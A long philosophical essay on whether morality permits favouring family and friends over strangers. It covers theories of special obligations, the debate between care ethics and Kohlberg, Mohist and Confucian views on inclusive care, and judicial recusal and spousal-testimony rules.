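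Scheffler didn't regard this as a refutation. He thought special responsibilities and the complaint against them both have deep roots in ordinary morality. A partialist can accept the complaint and limit what special obligations cover. *Parental partiality and justice* (Seglow, 2017) describes two ways to do this for parents. One is to give them a right only to what a close relationship with their child requires, which would plausibly include bedtime stories but not a place at an expensive school. The other is to make justice one of the limits on how far they may favour their child. Both keep special obligations but give C, or the state acting for C, a better chance of compensation.

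### The racist's version

Partialists still need to answer the racist who defends favouring his own race by saying "they are my people". He can call his reason agent-relative, as Ruth can when she helps her friend, and he can expect members of other races to favour their own.

Impartialists sometimes treat the comparison with racism as a decisive objection to partiality, but it is a bigger problem for some accounts than for others. Accounts based on promises, upbringing or dependence can answer it, because the racist has promised nothing to white people in general, and they haven't raised him or come to depend on him. The projects view is more vulnerable, because white supremacy can be the centre of somebody's life. Its defenders have to add that a project must be worth pursuing. *Partiality and Meaning* (2025) develops a similar idea, arguing that central cases of legitimate partiality are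 meaningful because they take us beyond our own limitations and connect us with something of value outside ourselves. This separates friendship from racism if we already know that friends have the right sort of value and racial purity doesn't, an assumption that is hardly controversial but that the racist would reject.

Kolodny tried in 2010 to explain more generally which relationships belong on the list. He started with single encounters. If someone helps Ruth once, she has reason to be grateful, and if she hurts someone, she has reason to make amends. A friendship is a long history of encounters in which two people have helped and confided in each other. Kolodny argued that our reasons for responding to such a history "resonate" with our reasons for responding to its parts, meaning that they are similar in kind but also reflect the importance of a shared history. Two white people who have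 never met have no encounters to respond to. Sharing a skin colour with someone on one occasion is no reason to do anything for them, so sharing it for a lifetime isn't either.

This is the best answer to the racist so far, because it explains why some race-related ties look quite different instead of only stipulating that race itself doesn't ground obligations. *Three Kinds of Race-Related Solidarity* lists features of a real community, including meaningful bonds, mutual support and a sense of linked fate. People who have resisted segregation together may have all of these, and they have done something for one another that calls for a response.

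The theory has gaps, however. It isn't obvious why single encounters should be the basic unit, or why a friendship is more than the sum of them. Parents have had almost no encounters with a newborn, and Kolodny discussed parents and children in a separate article. Compatriots are an intermediate case. Ruth and her fellow citizen have never met, but both have obeyed the same laws and paid for the same hospitals, and people who do their share in a common task seem to owe each other something.

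Partialists have another reply that doesn't depend on saying correctly which relationships justify partiality. Racists have usually wanted to deny other people jobs, votes and safety, not just to give their own group a little extra, and even a mother may not do that for her child. But this reply doesn't explain what is wrong with a milder racist, such as a man who gives generously to charity but only to white families. For that, a partialist does need something like Kolodny's theory.

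### What an impartialist can accept

An impartialist can easily accept the first two accounts, since promises, gratitude and vulnerability create duties for everyone on the same terms. Goodin's lifeguard model is itself impartialist. An impartialist can also accept the projects view if it only grants permissions, since Scanlon's theory leaves room for everyone's projects. None of these accounts requires Ruth to weigh everyone equally each time she spends money, but they all allow someone to defend her partiality from a standpoint that favours nobody.

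An impartialist can also agree that friendship is good for its own sake and add it to the list of things worth promoting, but can't accept the reasons that are supposed to come with that value. If friendship is simply a good to promote, then Ruth ought to let her own friendship collapse if doing so would rescue two friendships between strangers. Scheffler and Kolodny would say that someone who reasoned like this had misunderstood what it is to value a friend. Ruth's friendship gives her reasons to look after her friend rather than to increase the amount of friendship in the world.

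Impartialists can take over even less of Jeske's view, because her basic reasons rest on nothing further that an impartial principle could supply. Keller's view may be harder for them to answer because it is closer to their own starting point. He agrees that the friend and the stranger have the same value, but denies that Ruth must therefore respond to them in the same way. If he is right, Sidgwick's first principle is true but doesn't imply equal weighing.

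On any of these last three views, a judge who tells Ruth that she owes her friend no more than the stranger abroad is wrong about what Ruth owes, just as someone who adds up the benefits correctly but overlooks a promise would be. Lange describes the argument between reductionists and their opponents as an impasse, and quotes R. Jay Wallace's admission that there is no knock-down argument for his own view that some special obligations are irreducible. Even if Wallace is right, Ruth could make the opposite mistake. On Jeske's view, if she spent every spare pound on her friends and never thought about the stranger, she would be ignoring a reason as basic as the ones she acted on.

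## Care ethics and the criticism of detached judgment

In the 1960s and 1970s the Harvard psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg tried to measure how mature a person's moral judgment is. He told people a short story about a hard choice, asked what the character should do, and scored their reasons rather than their verdict. On his six-stage scale, people at stages one and two judge fairness by what individuals need or want. At stage three they go by the expectations of those close to them, and at stage four by law and social order. At stages five and six they reason from principles of equality and reciprocity, which they can use to criticise their own society's laws.

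Someone who sides with a friend out of loyalty will probably score around stage three, while someone who reasons like Kant or Rawls will score at five or six. If the scale is sound, psychologists can use interviews to show that people who judge impartially have developed further than those who don't.

### Jake and Amy

In *Images of Relationship*, a reprinted chapter of her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, Kohlberg's colleague Carol Gilligan (2005) argued that Kohlberg had built one moral outlook into his scale. She compared what two eleven-year-old classmates said about whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug. His wife will die without it, but he can't afford it and the druggist refuses to lower the price.

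Jake thinks Heinz should steal the drug to save his wife. He reasons that a life is worth more than money, and that the druggist can earn another thousand dollars from somebody else, but Heinz can't get his wife back. Jake calls the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans" and expects a judge to reach the same answer. He scored between stages three and four on Kohlberg's scale.

Amy thought Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, but that his wife shouldn't die either. She said he could borrow the money, and that if he went to jail, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to get her more of the drug. She was sure that Heinz and the druggist could find another way if they talked long enough, perhaps by agreeing that Heinz would pay later. As the interviewer kept repeating the questions, Amy became less and less confident. She scored between stages two and three, a full stage below Jake.

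Gilligan thinks the interviewer misunderstood Amy. He wanted to know whether Heinz should act, but Amy took it for granted that Heinz should and was working out how. Jake saw a conflict between life and property, while Amy saw a druggist who had failed to respond to a sick woman. Gilligan wanted to describe this difference without ranking one child's answer above the other's.

Neither Jake nor Amy gives Heinz's wife extra weight for being his wife. Jake says that Heinz should steal the drug even if he doesn't love her, and Amy says that he should try to save a stranger who had nobody else. The two children therefore disagree about how to judge, not about partiality. Jake ranks the claims, while Amy looks for a way to keep everyone involved talking to one another.

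A defender of Kohlberg can fairly complain that Amy changes the story, in which the druggist has already refused. In the medicine case, talking cannot produce a second dose. But most real conflicts leave more options open, and someone who treats them all as math problems will miss solutions such as a loan or a payment plan. An interviewer who uses only stories with fixed options gives Amy little chance to show what she is good at.

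Kohlberg ranked the stages as he did because he thought people passed through them in a fixed order, and that each stage let them resolve conflicts they couldn't resolve before. The order alone is weak evidence that the later stages are better, since most people also get worse at picking up a foreign accent as they grow up. And whether a conflict has been resolved *well* depends on what ought to count. A rule that ignores family ties will quickly settle a dispute between one's own child and a stranger's, but a partialist will say that it settles the dispute wrongly. Kohlberg therefore needed an independent argument for impartial principles before he could treat a high score as an improvement, because otherwise the score might only measure how far a person agrees with him.

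Gilligan has a version of the same problem. In her interviews with women who were considering an abortion, she found a sequence of her own, from concern for oneself, through self-sacrifice, to care that includes both oneself and others. She clearly thought the last was the most mature, so she can't object to ranking as such. Both scales put thinking only of oneself at the bottom, and it would be hard to find a moral theory that didn't.

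Care ethics and impartial judgment may not be entirely opposed. Larrabee (1993) says in *An Ethic of Care* that Gilligan meant to supplement Kohlberg's theory rather than overturn it, and that Kohlberg later gave care and responsibility some place in his account of moral development.

### Women, men and the two orientations

Gilligan also thought that women typically reason from care and men from justice, though she allowed that either sex could do both. She criticized Kohlberg partly because his scale seemed to put women below men. According to EBSCO's *Women's psychology according to Carol Gilligan*, Kohlberg reported in 1969 that women typically scored at stage three and men at stage four. But he had compared working men with their wives, and their different lives could explain the gap.

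In 2000, Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, combined the existing research in a meta-analysis. They measured the gap between the sexes as

d = (men's average − women's average) / standard deviation within each sex

so a negative number means that women scored higher. For care, d was −0.28. For justice, it was 0.19. Hyde, in *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis*, lists 160 reports behind the figure for care and 95 behind the figure for justice.

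These differences are small. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both sexes, about 61 percent of women use care reasoning more than the average man does, where 50 percent would mean no difference. About 58 percent of men use justice reasoning more than the average woman does. Hyde notes that when d is 0.20, the curves for the two groups share 85 percent of their area. Jaffee and Hyde concluded that the evidence doesn't strongly support the claim that care is predominantly women's way of reasoning and justice men's. The psychologist Larry Nucci likewise says that most of the evidence shows both sexes using both. Women also didn't do much worse than men on Kohlberg's own measure. Lawrence Walker, whose 1984 review appears in Larrabee's anthology, looked at 108 studies and found very few sex differences.

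This doesn't refute the philosophical claim, because whether Amy reasons well doesn't depend on how many girls reason like her. If Kohlberg undervalued care, he undervalued it in boys too. But Gilligan loses a piece of evidence. A scale that puts half of humanity a stage below the other half is probably flawed, but if women don't score lower, critics of the scale have to argue directly that care is a mature way to judge.

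### The one caring and the one cared for

Several philosophers have made that argument. According to Carse (1991), in *The 'Voice of Care'*, they mainly criticize the beliefs that impartiality is the mark of the moral point of view and that moral judgment means applying principles dispassionately.

In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher of education Nel Noddings starts from a relationship between two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". The one-caring is absorbed for a while in what the other person is going through, and her energy shifts from her own plans to his. In a passage reprinted in Thompson Rivers University's *Feminist Ethics*, Noddings calls this "feeling with" the other and distinguishes it from asking how *I* would feel in his place.

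A teacher who loves mathematics will learn little about a student who hates it by imagining herself in his seat, because she would enjoy being there. Noddings wants her to start from how bleak and frightening the subject looks to him, and to work out with him what to do about it. Noddings also holds that the caring is incomplete if the student never recognises the teacher's efforts as care, however good her intentions were.

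A judge of this kind must attend to what a particular person needs and to how he receives her help. She can't do this by consulting a rule, since two students who fit the same rule may need different things. When she is tired and doesn't feel like helping, she draws on her memories of caring and being cared for, and on her picture of herself at her best.

Virginia Held, in *The Ethics of Care* (2006), thinks that this puts too much emphasis on what happens inside the carer. She treats care as both a practice and a value. As a practice, care is the work of meeting needs, and an affectionate son who keeps forgetting his father's insulin does it badly. As a value, care is a standard for criticising existing practices, such as those of a nursing home that keeps its residents clean but never lets them befriend the staff. Held's judge therefore looks at the relationship, including whether the people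 in it trust each other, as well as at one person's motives or the sum of benefits.

Held is also suspicious of general principles as justifications. She suggests that a woman should honour her father because this particular father is worth honouring, for reasons that only the history of their relationship can supply. An impartialist will reply that any other father with exactly the same history would deserve the same honour. That is true, and Held can accept it. Her better point is that nobody could have written the relevant history into a rule in advance as a condition, so a judge who knows only the rule doesn't know enough to tell whether this father deserves honour.

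### Asking instead of imagining

In *The Generalized and the Concrete Other* (1985), the philosopher Seyla Benhabib took up the dispute between Gilligan and Kohlberg and tried to keep something from both sides. She distinguishes seeing a person as a "generalized other", a rational being with the same rights and duties as ourselves, from seeing her as a "concrete other", an individual with her own history, needs and feelings. The first view sets aside everything that makes her different. Benhabib thinks moral theorists since Hobbes have mostly attended to the generalized other and left the concrete one to private life.

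Benhabib argues that setting aside what distinguishes people fails by universalist theorists' own standards. They ask us to treat like cases alike, and to test a judgment by reversing positions with everyone it affects. But we can't tell whether two people are in like situations unless we know how each of them understands her situation. And if we set aside everything that distinguishes another person from ourselves, we can't imagine changing places with her. We are then likely to imagine someone familiar instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Benhabib's complaint that universalist theories have been "substitutionalist", because their authors took the experience of propertied or professional white men as the human standard.

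This is a strong objection to Rawls, whose choosers don't know their own aims. It is weaker against Hare and Harsanyi, who want a judge to take on each person's actual preferences. Even so, they have her do it in her imagination, and people often imagine others badly. The parent in the medicine case might assume that 8 more years would mean the same to the stranger's child as to their own, and never ask. Benhabib concludes that moral judgment needs real conversation, in which the other person can correct us. (Iris Marion Young goes further and calls impartiality a fiction, and Margaret Urban Walker has related doubts about detached observers.)

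Nancy Fraser, who restates this argument sympathetically, admits she isn't fully persuaded by Benhabib's move from universalist tests to Gilligan's kind of judgment. The argument doesn't seem to justify partiality. A judge could talk at length to both families, learn everything about each child, and still give the same weight to the same interest. Benhabib would accept the universal part, since she calls her own position "interactive universalism", and *Benhabib and a Public Space for Concrete Selves* (2017) describes her two kinds of other as lying on a continuum. So her judge has to know people as individuals to be fair to them, but it doesn't follow that she may favour the ones she knows best.

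### People nobody is caring for

Noddings wrote in *Caring* that she was not obliged to care for starving children in Africa, because she couldn't complete the caring without abandoning people she was already bound to care for. Singer would find this appalling, and it is hard to defend. A stranger's donation can feed a child even if the two never meet. If "caring" means an encounter between two people, Noddings is right that she can't have one with a million children, but she hasn't shown that she owes them nothing else.

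Noddings later changed her position. In *Starting at Home* (2002), she distinguished caring *for* someone, which requires contact, from caring *about* people, which doesn't, and argued that caring about strangers is the source of our sense of justice. On her account, people first learn what it is to be cared for, then come to want it for others they will never meet, and support laws and charities for that reason. She still held that caring about people is worth little unless somebody ends up caring for them.

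Michael Slote tried to derive all of morality from care. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), he argues that an act is wrong if it reflects a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. Empathy extends to distant people, so we have obligations to them, but it is stronger when suffering is in front of us or when the sufferer is someone we love. Slote concludes that our obligations are stronger in those cases too. He thinks it would be worse to leave trapped miners to die than to skip buying safety equipment that would save more miners in the future. He also argues that a law is unjust if it reflects too little empathic concern in the people who made it.

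Slote's theory matches many people's reactions well. But the racist who favours "his people" is a problem for Slote too, because people tend to empathise more with those who look and talk like them. Slote can answer that such empathy isn't fully developed, but it is hard to explain through empathy alone why a mother's stronger feeling for her son is fully developed. The obvious explanation, that the racist ignores the equal standing of everyone else, comes from the impartial tradition.

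### Who does the caring

Feminists have been among the sharpest critics of care ethics. Larrabee reports the worry that societies run by men have long trained women to care because it benefited men, so praising women for caring may help keep them in that role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* records the harsher criticism that care ethics is a "slave morality", in which people with little power treat the service they can't refuse as a virtue. A woman who is absorbed in everyone else's needs, as Noddings recommends, may meet Noddings's ideal of the "one-caring" while being exhausted, poor and unable to leave.

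Gilligan answers that self-sacrifice is a stage women should grow out of. The women she considered most mature had come to see that caring for everyone except oneself is a mistake. Held can add that an exploitative relationship is bad by the standard of care itself, since one party's needs go unmet. Both answers seem right, but Gilligan's relies on the equal weighing her opponents defend, because a woman who asks why her own needs should count for less than her husband's is asking for both to be weighed equally.

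### Justice inside the family

A marriage can be unfair even when both people in it are kind. Suppose a wife gives up her job to raise the children while her husband builds a career. They love each other, and each notices when the other is tired or worried. After fifteen years he has a good salary and she has no recent work experience, so she would lose far more than he would if they separated. Both of them know this, and it affects who gets their way. Someone has to compare their positions to see what is wrong, because the couple already pay attention to each other and the unfairness remains.

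Susan Moller Okin made this kind of comparison in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she criticised Rawls for assuming that society consists of families but saying little about justice within them, even though families can divide work and money very unequally and some members suffer neglect or violence. Rawls later revised his views somewhat in response. Okin wanted to keep the veil of ignorance, but she wanted the people behind it not to know whether they would be men or women, and to apply their principles to the home. She proposed, for example, that when one partner works for pay and the other looks after the household, employers should split the wages equally between them.

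Okin also denied that Rawls's method is as cold as his critics suggest. She argued that people who don't know which position they will occupy have to consider each one from the point of view of the person in it, which in real life requires empathy and a willingness to listen. If she is right, impartial judgment at its best already requires much of what Benhabib asks for.

Held accepts that families need justice. She thinks parents should share housework fairly and treat sons and daughters alike, and that courts should usually put rights first. But she regards care as the wider framework, because people can care for one another for a long time without justice, while no child would live long enough to claim any rights without care.

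Held makes room for justice in her ethics of care, but she remains a partialist who doesn't think impartial principles always override family ties. One of her examples is a father who is also a teacher with an unusual gift for helping troubled children. His pupils might gain more from his extra hours than his own young child would. A rule consequentialist could still look for a general rule that lets him go home. Held thinks he may have good reason to go home even if the impartial arguments favour staying at school, because his relationship with his child matters in a way that those arguments leave out.

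## The Mohist and Confucian dispute over impartial care

Chinese philosophers were debating whether people should care more for their fathers than for strangers over two thousand years before Held. Mozi, who taught in the late fifth century BCE, wanted people to care about other families as they cared about their own. His followers, the Mohists, became rivals of the Confucians, who thought a good person loves parents most and others in decreasing degrees.

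Historians know little about Mozi's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* suggests that he was an artisan, probably a carpenter, and his school wanted a moral standard that anyone could apply, as a carpenter applies a set square. Chinese states were constantly at war at the time, and some Mohists specialised in defending cities under attack.

### What Mozi asked for

In *Universal Love I*, translated by W. P. Mei on the Chinese Text Project, Mozi says a ruler must find the cause of disorder before he can end it, as a doctor must find the cause of an illness before he can cure it. Mozi traces disorder to a lack of love for others. A thief loves only his own family, so he steals from other families to benefit it, and a lord who loves only his own state attacks other states. Mozi argues that if everyone regarded other people's families and states as their own, no one would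 steal or invade.

Mozi called his cure *jian ai*, often translated as "universal love". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers "inclusive care", because the Mohists usually meant a fairly dispassionate concern for people's welfare. It also points out that their writings offer a false choice between inclusive care and no concern for outsiders at all. They never seriously considered a person who cares about everybody but cares more about her own family.

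Equal concern doesn't rule out theft, either. A poor man who steals a blanket from a rich household may help his children more than he hurts the owners, in which case weighing everyone equally gives him a reason to take it. Most parents think stealing is wrong and so don't steal for their children, though they love them far more than the neighbours' children.

It is hard to tell how much equality Mozi wanted. Regarding other families as one's own sounds like equal weighing, but the full slogan is that people should care for each other inclusively and benefit each other in their dealings. This extends care to everyone but benefits only to people one actually deals with. Mozi's practical examples are also modest. People should not rob or invade each other, and they should help friends in need and support orphans and old people who have no family. The Mohists also counted kind fathers and filial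 sons among the things that make a society good, and a filial son must do more for his own parents than for other people's.

Later Mohists said that people should care equally about everyone but benefit some more than others, depending on their relationship. A parent who followed this advice could keep the medicine for their own child while caring just as much about the stranger's. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that people can separate care from treatment in this way, since it is hard to imagine a kind father who cares no more about his children than about anyone else's.

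*Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*, a discussion of an article by Loy Hui-chieh, denies that inclusive care required equal obligations, equal treatment or equal feelings. It considers a proposal that we need only be as concerned to get others out of need as we would be to get ourselves out. A difficult case for this proposal is an elderly couple who would be in need if their children stopped supporting them. If this support doesn't count as getting them out of need, the children could apparently stop it and still care for their parents as they should, which no Mohist believed. One could answer that the couple would then be in need, but this doesn't explain why their own children should be the ones to provide for them.

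### The man leaving for war

Mozi's most famous argument replies to people who said that inclusive care was a fine idea but useless. He imagines a man in armour about to leave for battle, or an envoy bound for a country so far away that he may never return. The traveller has to leave his parents, wife and children with one of two people. One believes in partiality. He tells himself that he can't possibly look after a friend as he looks after himself, and he doesn't feed a hungry friend. The other looks after his friend as he does himself, and his friend's parents as he does his own.

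Mozi thinks nobody would be foolish enough to choose the partial man, so he concludes that people who attack impartiality "condemn impartiality in word but prefer it in deed" (Philip J. Ivanhoe's translation, in *Episode 27 of This Is the Way*).

But Mozi makes the choice too easy. A man who lets his friend go hungry is partial to himself rather than to his friends and family, and most partialists would be appalled by him. The traveller could instead look for a loyal friend who puts his own household first, the traveller's family second and everyone else after that.

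Suppose there is a famine, and the caretaker has enough grain for ten people. His household has four members, the traveller's family has four, and forty neighbours are starving too. The loyal friend feeds both households and two of the neighbours. A caretaker who weighed all 48 people equally might draw lots, which would give each member of the traveller's family a 10 in 48 chance of eating, or about 21 percent. With grain for only four people, the loyal friend would feed his own household and the traveller's family would get nothing, whereas the lottery would still give each of them a chance of about 8 percent. So the traveller does better with the equal weigher if he expects his friend to have nothing to spare, and otherwise he does better with the friend. (Mozi's impartial man may not be an equal weigher at all. Mozi describes him helping only a friend and the friend's parents, which an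 unusually loyal friend would do too.)

Even if the traveller did choose someone who weighs everyone's interests equally, he would do so out of worry for his own family. He also wouldn't have to become impartial himself, just as a woman who wants an unsentimental surgeon for her son needn't try to be unsentimental about him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the Mohists nevertheless saw a contradiction. They assumed that anyone making such a choice was choosing a *dao*, a way of life for everybody to follow. If the traveller wants everyone except himself to be impartial, he has no consistent way of life to recommend. This is a good answer to a free rider, but a way of life can require different conduct in different roles. The rule "Look after your own family, and look after any family you have agreed to protect as if it were yours" applies to everyone, including the traveller,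 and gives him what he wants from a caretaker.

Mozi's second version of the argument is harder to resist. During a plague, one ruler reflects that life is short and neglects his starving people, while another puts his people before himself. Everybody would rather live under the second. The first ruler is again selfish rather than partial, but most people would also prefer the second to a ruler devoted to his cousins. A partialist can easily agree, because looking after everyone is a ruler's job. Modern experiments also suggest that people want different things from a leader than from a friend.

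### Other people's parents

Mozi's critics also asked whether someone who practised inclusive care would neglect his own parents. Mozi replied that a filial son wants other people to love his parents. Since people tend to return what they receive, he argued, the son should start by benefiting other people's parents.

This is like Parfit's case of the two parents who each own a dose and do better for their own children by helping each other's. The son in Mozi's argument also has a partial aim, and helps other people's parents as a means to it. The argument therefore gives him no reason to care about them equally, or to help people who can't repay him. Yet orphans and childless old people were among those Mozi most wanted to protect. Mozi needs his other argument, that inclusive care benefits the world as a whole, to include them.

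Besides appealing to gratitude, Mozi thought rulers could make inclusive care normal by praising and rewarding it, and by punishing people who refused. His example was Lord Ling of Chu, who liked slender waists. Lord Ling's officials limited themselves to one meal a day until they had to lean on walls to stand up. Mozi reasoned that if people would do this to please a ruler, they could surely learn to help each other, which is easier and does them good. He may be right that rulers can change how people behave, but just as the officials could starve themselves without coming to love slender waists, people can help each other to please a ruler without necessarily coming to care about each other.

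### Mencius and the two roots

Confucians thought concern should extend beyond the family. In Eno's (2015) translation of *The Analects of Confucius*, Confucius explains *ren*, or humaneness, as "Cherish people", and a disciple calls all men the brothers of a good man. But Confucians also held that people should care more for their family than for others, a view philosophers often call graded love.

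Most ancient critics of the Mohists objected to their austerity, dislike of music and plain funerals. The Confucian Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, was unusual in attacking inclusive care directly. *Episode 28 of This Is the Way* gives Van Norden's translation of a passage in which Mencius complains that the doctrines of Mozi and of Yang Zhu, who taught people to live for themselves, fill the world. He says that Yang's followers have no ruler and Mozi's have no father, and that this makes them animals. This is unfair to the Mohists, who wanted sons to be filial. But Mencius may have meant that if a man gives his father only the concern he gives everyone, he has a father in little more than the biological sense.

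His argument with a Mohist named Yi Zhi is more careful. As *One or Two Roots?* recounts, Yi Zhi asked for a meeting, and Mencius first said he was ill, then later said he would correct him. Mencius objected that Yi Zhi had given his own parents lavish funerals, although Mohists believed in cheap ones. Yi Zhi replied through a go-between that people should love everyone without distinction, but begin with their parents. He cited an old saying about treating people as one would a baby.

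Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really believed that people could love a neighbour's child as much as a brother's. He said that Heaven gives each thing one root and that Yi Zhi was giving it two. He then described an age when people left their dead parents in ditches. Some of them came back and found foxes and flies eating the bodies. They broke into a sweat, though not for other people to see, and fetched baskets and shovels to bury their parents.

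On the usual interpretation, Mencius argues that morality grows from natural feelings such as this horror, and that Yi Zhi has added a doctrine with no such root. *Normative Theory in the Mencius* argues instead that Mencius is accusing the Mohists of holding two kinds of attitude at once, one toward particular people and one toward everybody. If so, the complaint is less damaging, because many people love their parents and also care about humanity. The later Mohists' distinction between care and treatment was one way to combine the two.

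The usual interpretation also has to account for Mencius's best-known example. He says that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not because they wanted to please the child's parents or win praise. This alarm doesn't depend on being related to the child, so concern for strangers seems to have a natural root of its own. Mencius can reply that alarm at a child in danger is much less than love. He is probably right that few people love a neighbour's child as much as a brother's, but Yi Zhi was talking about how people *ought* to care, and they might be able to change how they do.

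### Whether care for strangers grows at home

Mencius compared moral feelings to seeds that people have to cultivate. He advised a king to treat the elders of his own family properly and then extend the same treatment to other people's elders. Eno describes devotion to parents as an essential foundation for virtue in Confucian thought. If care for strangers grows out of care for family, a reformer who weakens family love to make people more impartial may leave them caring less about everyone.

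The Mohists had a good answer to the Confucians, since Mozi's thief loves his own family and still robs other people. They also refused to treat parents as a moral standard, because few parents are benevolent. They rejected custom too, and one Mohist essay describes a country whose people ate their first-born sons and said it was good for the younger brothers.

The Mohists took their moral standard from Heaven, a god who cares for and benefits everybody. This gives little support to their case for impartial care because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they had already built impartial benevolence into their idea of Heaven. But they were right that people need some way to notice when their families have taught them badly. A Confucian can accept this and still believe that most people first learn to care at home.

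The Mohist Yi Zhi accepted that love begins with parents, but he and Mencius disagreed about whether people should continue to love their parents most. An account of how people learn to care can't settle this. Children first learn to be honest with their families, but it doesn't follow that they may lie more freely to strangers. Mencius still has to show that a son owes his father more care than he owes other people.

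### The stolen sheep

A provincial ruler, the Lord of She, told Confucius about an upright man in his district who had testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that among the upright men of his own district, fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and "uprightness lies therein". Eno notes that other texts praise the son who testified.

Confucius says that a son who covers up his father's theft is being upright, which is harder to understand than saying that loyalty outweighs uprightness. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, tries to explain how covering up could be upright. On this account, the son should get his father to mend his ways, best by confronting him about the theft. The father is more likely to listen if his son hasn't exposed him.

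This is a sensible way to handle a father who can feel shame. But if he feels none and steals another sheep, the case for keeping quiet gets weaker, and Confucius doesn't suggest that the son should then testify. Keeping quiet also leaves the owner without his sheep. The son could return it or pay for it without informing on his father, though Confucius doesn't mention this either.

Mozi praised Kings Wen and Wu for rewarding and punishing people without favouring their own relatives, so he would presumably have wanted a magistrate to punish the father. It is less clear that he would have wanted the son to testify, since he also valued filial sons. Many modern legal systems punish thieves but excuse some of their relatives from giving evidence.

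Mencius separated these roles in a more serious case. A pupil asked him what would happen if the father of Shun, a legendary sage-king, killed a man. Mencius answered that the judge should arrest the father and that Shun had no right to stop him. But Shun would then throw away his kingdom like an old sandal, secretly carry his father off, and live happily with him by the sea. Mencius doesn't mention the dead man's sons, who may have been just as devoted to their own father.

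## Impartial adjudication without an impartialist ethics

Mencius accepted both that the judge would arrest Shun's father and that Shun would run away with his father, and he saw no inconsistency. One person could hold both roles at different times. A judge might spend the morning deciding cases without caring who wins, then go home and pay for piano lessons for her own son and no other child. She could even say that parents should put their own children first without giving either side in her courtroom reason to doubt her impartiality.

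Hooker (2013), in *Egoism, partiality, impartiality*, offers a test that explains why. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, a person who applies a rule across a set of cases fails to apply it impartially if and only if both of these are true:

- Partiality guides the person in at least some of the cases.
- This conflicts with being guided by the distinctions that the rule marks as pivotal.

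Acting out of love therefore does not by itself fail the standard. Suppose the rule is that people who own medicine may put their own child first unless another child would gain far more. This rule makes both whose child it is and the size of the gap pivotal. A parent who keeps the dose out of love for their child is guided by partiality, but the rule allows this if 8 years against 5 isn't "far more", so there is no conflict.

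Now suppose the dose belongs to a hospital, whose rule is to give it to the patient who would gain most. The pharmacist's child is on the ward and would gain 5 years, while another patient would gain 8. If she gives the dose to her child, she fails the test, because the rule doesn't depend on whose child a patient is. She also seems to fail if her child would gain 8 years and the other patient 5, but she gives her child the dose without looking at the other patient's chart. Her choice follows the rule, but the number of years didn't guide it, and her colleagues couldn't tell this from the result.

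Vague rules make favouritism even harder to spot. Hooker describes Ivan, who must reward people in proportion to their contribution. Ivan counts strength for more than planning because he likes strong people better than clever ones. Each of his awards fits some reasonable reading of "contribution", but Hooker still thinks he isn't applying the rule impartially. Judges who must decide what counts as "reasonable care" have the same kind of freedom.

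Partialists can condemn the pharmacist as firmly as anyone. Cottingham is partial to his own daughter, but he thinks a judge must not decide a case in favour of her own cousin. Cottingham says, in a passage that Hooker quotes, that people in such jobs control goods in trust for an institution, and he compares handing those goods to favourites with giving someone else's bicycle to one's child.

### Judges with relatives in the case

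American federal judges swear to "administer justice without respect to persons" and to "do equal right to the poor and to the rich". The oath, in the U.S. Code's *Oaths of justices and judges*, covers the duties of the office and contains no promise about how judges will treat their own families.

The same chapter of the U.S. Code requires a judge to withdraw if she, her husband, or anyone within the third degree of relationship to either of them is a party to the case, a lawyer in it or a likely witness. She must also withdraw if she knows that one of them has an interest the outcome could substantially affect. The statute uses the civil law method, which counts each step up to the common ancestor and each step back down as one degree. A son is one degree away, a brother two, a niece three and a first cousin four, so these requirements don't apply to Cottingham's judge. She would probably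 still have to withdraw under the general rule, which applies whenever someone might reasonably question a judge's impartiality.

The parties can waive the general rule once the judge has disclosed her connection, but not the listed grounds. Someone who sues the judge's brother can't agree to let her hear the case, even if he trusts her. If a judge discovers late that her family has a stake in a party, the statute lets her keep some cases by selling the shares, but it has no similar remedy when the conflict is a family relationship.

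These rules assume that a judge cares more about her brother than about other people, and they give the case to somebody else rather than require her to care less about him. Partialists will welcome this, but it isn't much evidence for their view, because a strict impartialist could defend the same rules as a precaution against partiality without approving of it.

India's *Restatement of values of judicial life*, which a conference of chief justices adopted in 1999, is slightly better evidence. It forbids judges to hear a case that concerns a family member, close relation or friend. It also forbids them to accept gifts or hospitality from anyone except those same people. The relationships that disqualify a judge from a case also make a gift acceptable, which looks more like approval of partiality outside the courtroom than grudging tolerance of it.

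Other codes make exceptions for emergencies. *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* (2002) bars judges from deciding cases with which any member of their family is associated. It was drafted by the Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity, whose members were mostly senior judges from Africa and South Asia. But its rule on economic interests allows a judge whose family stands to gain or lose money to sit if no other tribunal can be formed, or if the case is urgent and delay could cause a serious miscarriage of justice. The drafters evidently thought that a judge with something at stake could still try to decide fairly, and that this was better than having no judge.

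### A wife's evidence

Courts sometimes protect partial bonds. In *Trammel v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how far a marriage may keep evidence out of a trial. Customs officers in Hawaii had found four ounces of heroin on Elizabeth Trammel. She agreed to testify against her husband, Otis, in return for immunity and lenient treatment, and her testimony was almost the whole case against him. Otis tried to stop her. Under *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), neither spouse could testify against the other unless both consented.

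The Court began from the principle that the public has a right to everyone's evidence, so any exception must serve a public good that outweighs the search for truth. The modern argument for letting a husband block his wife's testimony was that it protected the harmony of marriage. Bentham had complained in 1827 that the rule let a man turn his house into "a den of thieves" and gave him a ready accomplice for every crime. The justices thought that once a wife was willing to testify, the marriage probably had little harmony left to protect. They also pointed out that if her husband could silence her, the government would have less reason to offer her leniency, so he might escape justice while she was treated more harshly.

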